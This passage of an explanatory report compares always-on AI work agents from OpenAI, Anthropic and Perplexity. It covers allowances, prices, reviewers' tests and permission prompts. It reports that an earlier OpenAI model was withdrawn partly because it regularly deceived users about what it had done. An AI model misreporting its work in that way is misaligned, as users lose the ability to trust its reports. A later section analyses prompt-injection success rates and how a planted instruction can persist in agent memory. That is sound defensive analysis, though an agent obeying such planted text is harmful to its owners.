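That allowance has changed several times since September. On the day of the Dots launch, OpenAI emailed subscribers about a planned cut to the $200 Pro plan's allowance. After complaints, it cancelled the cut on October 30. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, reported that the company was doubling the limits on Business Premium and all three Pro plans. However, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, subscribers to the $200 plan who already had the higher allowance kept it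 and did not receive an increase.

In late November, OpenAI corrected a billing mistake it had made when it launched GPT-6.2. The same work now uses more of the allowance, and paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster, according to *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026). At 1.4 times the earlier rate, an allowance that used to last seven days would last five.

OpenAI also planned to give Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one allowance for both ChatGPT and Codex starting in December. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that the company will measure it in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Quick answers in Instant chat won't count. A subscriber who reaches the limit can wait for it to reset, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits for eligible features. The article doesn't cover dots, and OpenAI's list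 of features that credits can pay for on personal plans doesn't include them, so subscribers may not be able to buy more time for a dot.

The amount of work an allowance will cover is hard to predict. In ChatGPT Work and Codex, Pro and Business Premium have no limit for each five-hour period, but Plus and Business Standard do. OpenAI estimates that this limit allows 5 to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra, depending on the task. Those estimates are for messages handled on the user's own machine, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that work in the cloud can use more.

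Anthropic's Duet shares the limits of the subscriber's Claude plan rather than having its own allowance. This is the simplest system, since there is only one limit to track.

**Perplexity's teammates use credits from a monthly allowance.** The Max plan includes 10,000, which teammates share with the user's other tasks in Computer. Ordinary searches don't use any. The number of credits per task isn't fixed, because harder tasks use more. Sugue says credit use rises with running several agents at once, working with large files or codebases, and running automations frequently.

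Perplexity shows the balance on the user's account page. Subscribers can turn on auto-refill, which buys more credits, and set a spending limit. With auto-refill on, a month can cost more than $200, so the spending limit matters most for someone whose teammates work unattended.

### How an agent can use up its allowance overnight

An always-on agent can keep drawing on a user's allowance all night, even if it finds nothing worth reporting, whereas a chatbot mostly uses it only while the person is typing.

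How often a teammate runs a task can greatly affect how many credits it uses. Suppose the furniture workshop's purchasing teammate used five credits (an invented figure) each time it checked the inbox. Hourly checks would use 120 credits a day, or 3,600 in a 30-day month, leaving most of the 10,000 credits for other jobs. Checks every ten minutes would use 720 a day and exhaust the 10,000 on the fourteenth day, even if only three emails in that time had mattered.

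The workshop could avoid most of this cost by setting the teammate to start when a new email arrives. An unexpectedly large job could still use many credits. If a supplier sent a 400-page catalogue at midnight and the teammate started four agents to compare it with older catalogues, the owner would find out only in the morning. The owner could instruct the teammate to ask before starting extra agents or opening very large files. The spending limit would still be necessary, because the teammate might be halfway through a job before it was clear how large the job was.

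Dots can also start work that nobody has requested, which makes their usage harder to predict. OpenAI's December update added a screen that lists what a dot is monitoring and working on, where users can delete tasks or pause the dot. If the workshop's dot were still comparing hinge suppliers a month after the owner had chosen one, deleting that task would reduce usage without affecting the plywood search.

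### The cheapest way for one person to get each agent

| Agent | Cheapest plan | Monthly cost | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dot | ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Aged 18 or over, in a supported region |
| Duet | Claude Pro | $20 at its 2023 price | In the US, with an invitation from the waitlist |
| A teammate | Perplexity Max | $200 | An individual account, used on the web |

Perplexity Max costs about $167 a month with annual billing, but the subscriber has to pay $2,000 at once, which is a large commitment for a research preview. OpenAI doesn't offer annual billing on Pro, so its subscribers can leave after any month.

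The workshop's owner could test a dot for a month for $20. Testing a teammate for a month would cost $200, because in most countries Perplexity accepts refund requests for a monthly plan only within 24 hours. Brain, the project's memory, would update about once in those 24 hours. Customers in the EU, the UK and Turkey get 14 days to request a refund, and those in South Korea and Brazil get seven.

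These prices exclude tax, extra credits and subscriptions to the services an agent connects to. Duet also requires an invitation, so someone who subscribes to Claude Pro only for Duet would be paying for the rest of Claude until the invitation arrived.

### What a five-person firm would pay

Suppose the workshop wants an agent for each of its five employees. OpenAI sells Business to teams of 2 to 200 people, so the workshop could buy five Standard seats. To get Teammates, it could buy five individual Max plans.

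| | Billed monthly | A year of monthly billing | With annual billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ChatGPT Business Standard seats | $125 a month | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| Five Perplexity Max plans | $1,000 a month | $12,000 | $10,000 |

The firm can't buy Duet as a team. Five employees in the United States could each subscribe to Claude Pro and join the waitlist, but the firm would have five personal accounts with no administrator.

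Five Perplexity Max plans cost eight times as much as five ChatGPT seats, but the workshop may not need all five, since colleagues can share one subscriber's teammates through Slack. A single plan would cost $200 a month, $75 more than the five ChatGPT seats. The whole workshop would then share 10,000 credits, or 2,000 per person, and rely on one employee's account.

The ChatGPT bill could also rise. Business lets a firm mix seat types, so the workshop could pay $225 a month to give the person in charge of purchasing a Premium seat and the others Standard seats. After an employee reaches a usage limit, OpenAI also lets the workspace buy credits for eligible work if the firm's spending controls allow it.

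The firm would also get fewer administrative features for its money from Perplexity. OpenAI's Business plan includes central billing, spending controls and single sign-on, and OpenAI doesn't train its models on the firm's data by default. With five individual Perplexity Max plans, each employee would have to opt out of training separately. Perplexity recommends Enterprise Max to companies that need stronger data security, but that plan doesn't include Teammates by default.

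The largest cost left out may be the employees' time. If each of the five spent ten minutes a day checking an agent's work, together they would spend 17.5 hours on it in a month of 21 working days. At $40 an hour, that would cost the workshop $700 a month, more than five times the price of its ChatGPT seats.

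## What users and testers have found so far

The time an agent saves is harder to establish than its price. Most of the outside evidence comes from people who tried an agent for a few hours or days on tasks they chose themselves. Dots has the most reviews. Duet has only a few because Anthropic limited it to a waitlist of US subscribers (CBS News, *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*, 2026). Teammates, which Sugue described as a preview for individual Max subscribers, has almost no reviews.

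### Dots: an insurance form and a long thread

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, put a dot to work within a couple of hours of getting access on launch day (Newton, 2026, *OpenAI connects the Dots*). He had just co-founded a podcast company and kept having to deal with unfamiliar paperwork. He gave the dot tasks and wrote his column while it worked. It turned down a radio invitation that clashed with another commitment, drafted an email to his lawyer about the company's vacation policy, and answered some questions from his bookkeeper.

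The hardest job was a form from an insurance broker, who wanted details of the company's new office, such as the number of floors and whether it had sprinklers. Newton didn't know them offhand. The dot found the lease, searched city websites, checked the budget documents and asked Newton follow-up questions. It answered all but two of the broker's questions. This is better evidence than the emails, because the dot had to work out where to look for each answer and combine several kinds of source.

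Newton also asked the dot what else needed doing. It drafted a meeting agenda from the transcript of an earlier meeting and prepared notes for a panel he was about to moderate. With his permission, it emailed his speaking agent about a possible clash in November.

Newton estimated that the dot did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his own effort, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). He could only guess how long an unfamiliar form would have taken him, and another half hour spent checking it would cut the saving from 105 minutes to 75. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but Dots still impressed him more than the other agents he had tried, though Duet wasn't out yet.

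Newton also reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, which supports Hunt's account of the decision. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour by some of its other agents too. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots launched with, is much better aligned, but an afternoon of testing can't do much to confirm that.

Every, a publication that reviews new AI models and agents, had a more mixed experience with Dots. Its dot caught a scheduling conflict, but it asked for permission repeatedly and missed messages. The missed messages are the more serious fault because monitoring is part of the agent's job. A user who tires of permission requests can change the settings, but nothing prompts them to look for a message the dot overlooked.

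In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) found the requests easier to tolerate. At first his dot could use only its own cloud computer, and it asked for access to other tools as his tasks required them. He found this pace natural, and it let him get comfortable with each new permission. These requests should become rarer as the dot gains access, so users may mind them less than repeated questions about similar actions.

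Voorhees had more trouble connecting the dot to his computers. He works on one Mac and runs scripts on two others, but a dot can connect to only one Mac at a time, and he has to authorise the connection on that machine. If he is in a coffee shop and wants the dot to change a script on one of the other two, he must first log in to that Mac remotely to grant access, which he may not be able to do on poor Wi-Fi.

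The single thread also became unwieldy within days. Search doesn't cover it, so Voorhees had to scroll back to find something the dot had given him earlier the same day. In the furniture workshop, a plywood quote from the morning could be buried under an afternoon's messages about hinges and invoices. Voorhees moved large projects into separate Codex threads and left the dot to manage them. He suspects that OpenAI still limits users to one dot mainly to avoid running out of server capacity.

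When Dots expanded to the UK and EU on December 2, Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* that his dot had already spotted something he had completely missed. He says dots work best once connected to the user's email and calendar.

Barlow's discovery resembles the conflict that Every's dot caught and the forgotten invoice in OpenAI's own example. Together, these cases make it likely that dots find useful things without being asked. They don't show how often, because reviewers remember the one good catch and seldom count the useless suggestions. To know whether the feature saves time, someone would have to record every suggestion for a few weeks, along with the problems the dot missed.

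### Duet: quick replies and unfinished plumbing

The fullest account of Duet is fig.blue's *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (2026), which a user named Nathan published eight days after the preview opened. He had seriously tried Muse, Dots and several similar agents, and he writes that Duet was the first to feel "more useful than tedious". It was already replacing most of his AI workflows. His work involves a lot of code, which he acknowledges probably makes Duet a better fit for him than for others.

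He first praises Duet's speed. He says it answers promptly even when it has background work, and it seemed faster to him than Opus in Anthropic's other apps, though he gives no timings.

He also reports that Duet can create channels for different pieces of work and keep them organised. This makes it less of a single conversation than Anthropic's launch material suggested. Each channel has its own access to GitHub repositories, and the threads it starts can have less access than the channel itself. The top level of Duet has an overview of everything but no detailed access. Nathan writes that this hierarchy is the innovation that matters most to him.

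An arrangement like this could keep the workshop's purchasing separate from its customer orders. It would also limit the damage from a prompt injection, since malicious text in one channel couldn't get the agent to open another channel's repositories. The separation isn't complete, because each channel can be seen and referred to from the others. fig.blue mentions per-channel limits only for GitHub, so they may not apply to an inbox or an accounting connector.

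Duet never asked Nathan for a password. It tended to use the connectors he already had in Claude. He complains that most assistants do little until the user hands over credentials. His experience fits Anthropic's description of how Duet handles credentials, but one user's experience can't show that the protections would stop an attacker.

The faults he found were in the software around the model. Some threads ran without appearing on the screen, so the user couldn't redirect them, but they still counted against the plan's allowance. Access to a repository sometimes failed to attach. He also prefers Dots for voice, because Duet only turns speech into text and doesn't hold a spoken conversation.

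Every's *Vibe Check* called Anthropic's personal agent "the first one we'd call a pro tool" but said its underlying infrastructure was unfinished.

Loosemore (2026), in *Duet is a polite agent*, asked Duet a household question about bin collections. It used WhenIsBins, a connector he had added to Claude's directory a couple of days earlier. His evidence for this is the explanation Duet gave when he asked how it had found the data, which is weaker than a record of the request. He was pleased that Duet's browser adds the label "claude-agent" when it visits a website, and he hopes Meta's Muse and other agents will do the same.

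The bin query was a household errand, a kind of task Anthropic says Duet is weaker at, but it was about as easy as errands get because it took only one lookup through a suitable connector. Booking a skip would be a better test, since Duet would have to compare firms, choose a date and pay. Neither Loosemore nor fig.blue describes a payment or the morning brief, two of Duet's most prominent features.

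### Teammates: one score, shared with automations

Karo (2026) reviewed Perplexity's agent in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027* on November 12, after nine months of almost daily use. Only the last eight days could have included Teammates. Karo gave automation and recurring work 7 out of 10, commenting that automations and Teammates work "but runs need checking". The score covers both features rather than Teammates alone.

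The rest of the scorecard concerns Computer, the system that Teammates runs on:

| Kind of work or quality | Karo's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Turning research into a finished document | 9 |
| Building small apps and dashboards | 7 |
| Automation and recurring work, including Teammates | 7 |
| Privacy and security | 7 |
| Predictable costs | 5 |
| Overall | 7.5 |

Karo recommends Computer for research-heavy work that the user reviews before it goes out. It is easy to review a market report this way, but much harder to review the work of a teammate that answers support emails all day. The low score for predictable costs is also a concern for anyone who wants a teammate to work unattended. Perplexity has added spending caps and a preview of the plan, but Karo still finds that the cost of a task varies a lot.

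The nine months of use also cover more than one version of the system. Karo counts three default orchestrators in Computer's first 68 days, so a strength or weakness that someone noticed in March may have belonged to a model that Perplexity has since replaced.

The same caution applies to *I Gave Perplexity Computer My To-Do List for a Week*, in which Ahmed tested Computer, not Teammates. Ahmed calls Computer the most capable orchestrator he has tried and also the least communicative. It ran research threads in parallel and built an interactive dashboard, but it never asked a clarifying question. When an instruction was ambiguous, it could spend hundreds of credits on the wrong interpretation.

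If such a mistake used 300 credits, that would be 3% of a Max subscriber's monthly 10,000. A user who is watching can stop the work after a few minutes, but a teammate that misunderstood its instructions could repeat the mistake every morning until its owner checked the results. After ten mornings, it would have used 30% of the month's credits. Perplexity lets users write rules for when a teammate should ask, which may help, but Ahmed's experience is a reason to test those rules on an ambiguous request first.

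### Prompt injection, measured

Reviews like these can't measure rare failures, because most reviewers will never see a serious error that happens, say, once in 500 tasks. Laboratory tests can run enough attempts to measure such failures, but they usually examine a model or a different product.

The closest published figure on prompt injection is for Claude in Chrome, an Anthropic product that works in the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests that combine techniques known to be effective. One classifier looks for injections in incoming content and another checks each action before it runs, so the figure is for the product with its safeguards. However, the model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the result can't be applied to Duet.

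If attacks on an agent succeeded at a rate of exactly 0.08%, or eight in 10,000 attempts, and the attempts were independent, 20 malicious emails reaching the workshop in a year would have a 1 − 0.9992²⁰, or about 1.6%, chance of at least one success. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 55%. An always-on agent gives attackers many more opportunities than a browser tool that someone opens twice a week. Attackers can also invent new techniques, which Anthropic warns may fall outside its evaluations.

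Despite the low figure, Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, handle contracts or open work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Much of an office agent's usefulness depends on access to such work accounts. The advice doesn't apply to Duet, whose browser runs separately from the user's own, but it shows how much risk Anthropic thinks can remain after a good test result.

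A success rate also doesn't measure how long an attack lasts, which matters for an agent with persistent memory. If a hidden instruction gets into the notes of an agent that runs six times a day, and the owner finds it after 30 days, one successful attack could have influenced 180 runs. To measure this, testers could plant an instruction, close the session and count how often the agent follows it in later sessions. They could also check whether deleting the note stops the behaviour, since the instruction may remain in old conversations that Duet can draw on or in project files that teammates can share.

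### How often should an agent ask?

The reviewers disagree about permission requests partly because they describe different kinds of questions. Voorhees's dot asked for access to tools. Newton's asked for facts it couldn't find, and for permission before it emailed his speaking agent. Ahmed wanted Computer to ask what he meant. More approval requests wouldn't have solved his problem, because an agent can ask for permission at every step and still be working on the wrong task.

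Each request costs some attention. If the workshop's owner takes 20 seconds to read one, and an hour of the owner's time is worth $40, a request costs about 22 cents. Whether it is worth that much depends on what a mistake would cost:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | The request pays for itself if it prevents one mistake in |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatting the price list | $2 of time to undo it | 9 requests |
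| Replying to the timber merchant | $2,520, if the reply accepts the higher price for three months | About 11,000 requests |

On these figures, the owner should let the agent reformat the list but insist on seeing the reply. However, the 22 cents doesn't include the effect of one approval request on the next. An owner who has just approved 40 harmless changes may approve the forty-first without noticing that it accepts $68 a sheet. The main reason to cut trivial requests is to help owners pay attention to the important ones.

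All three companies have tried to reduce the number of questions their agents ask. OpenAI's dots ask before sensitive actions, as Keverenge reported at the launch, and OpenAI uses auto-review as a further check. In Duet, Anthropic requires Claude to ask about a defined set of actions and has a classifier screen the rest. Anthropic goes further in Claude in Chrome when the side panel runs as a Cowork session. The default there is "Automatically approve", so Claude does what it judges to be lower-risk and pauses or stops when something looks unsafe. Users must switch to "Manually approve" to review every action. Anthropic still holds users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, including messages and purchases.

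Perplexity added plan previews to Computer in May, so users can see the whole plan before spending credits on it. The previews suit large jobs that someone starts at their desk, and they might have exposed some of the misreadings Ahmed complained about. They help less when an email starts a teammate at three in the morning, because the teammate must then wait for approval or go ahead under the rules in its brief.

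The evidence for these answers is weaker than the arguments. Voorhees's comfort with his dot's requests shows that a user can tolerate them in the first few days, while still curious and reading everything, but not what the same user will do in the third month. Automatic screening can't simply replace the user's approval, because Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed some real oversteps. None of the reviewers ran the test that would settle the matter, which is to give an agent the same tasks under strict and relaxed rules and count both the requests and the mistakes.

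An owner can collect some of this evidence by keeping a tally of requests and noting which ones needed a correction. Getting 100 replies to suppliers right in a row may not be enough to let the agent send the next one unchecked, because that record is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. If each error cost $2,520, a 3% error rate would cost an average of about $75 per reply, compared with 22 cents for reading it. Summer Yue's agent had also behaved well for weeks before she connected it to her main inbox.
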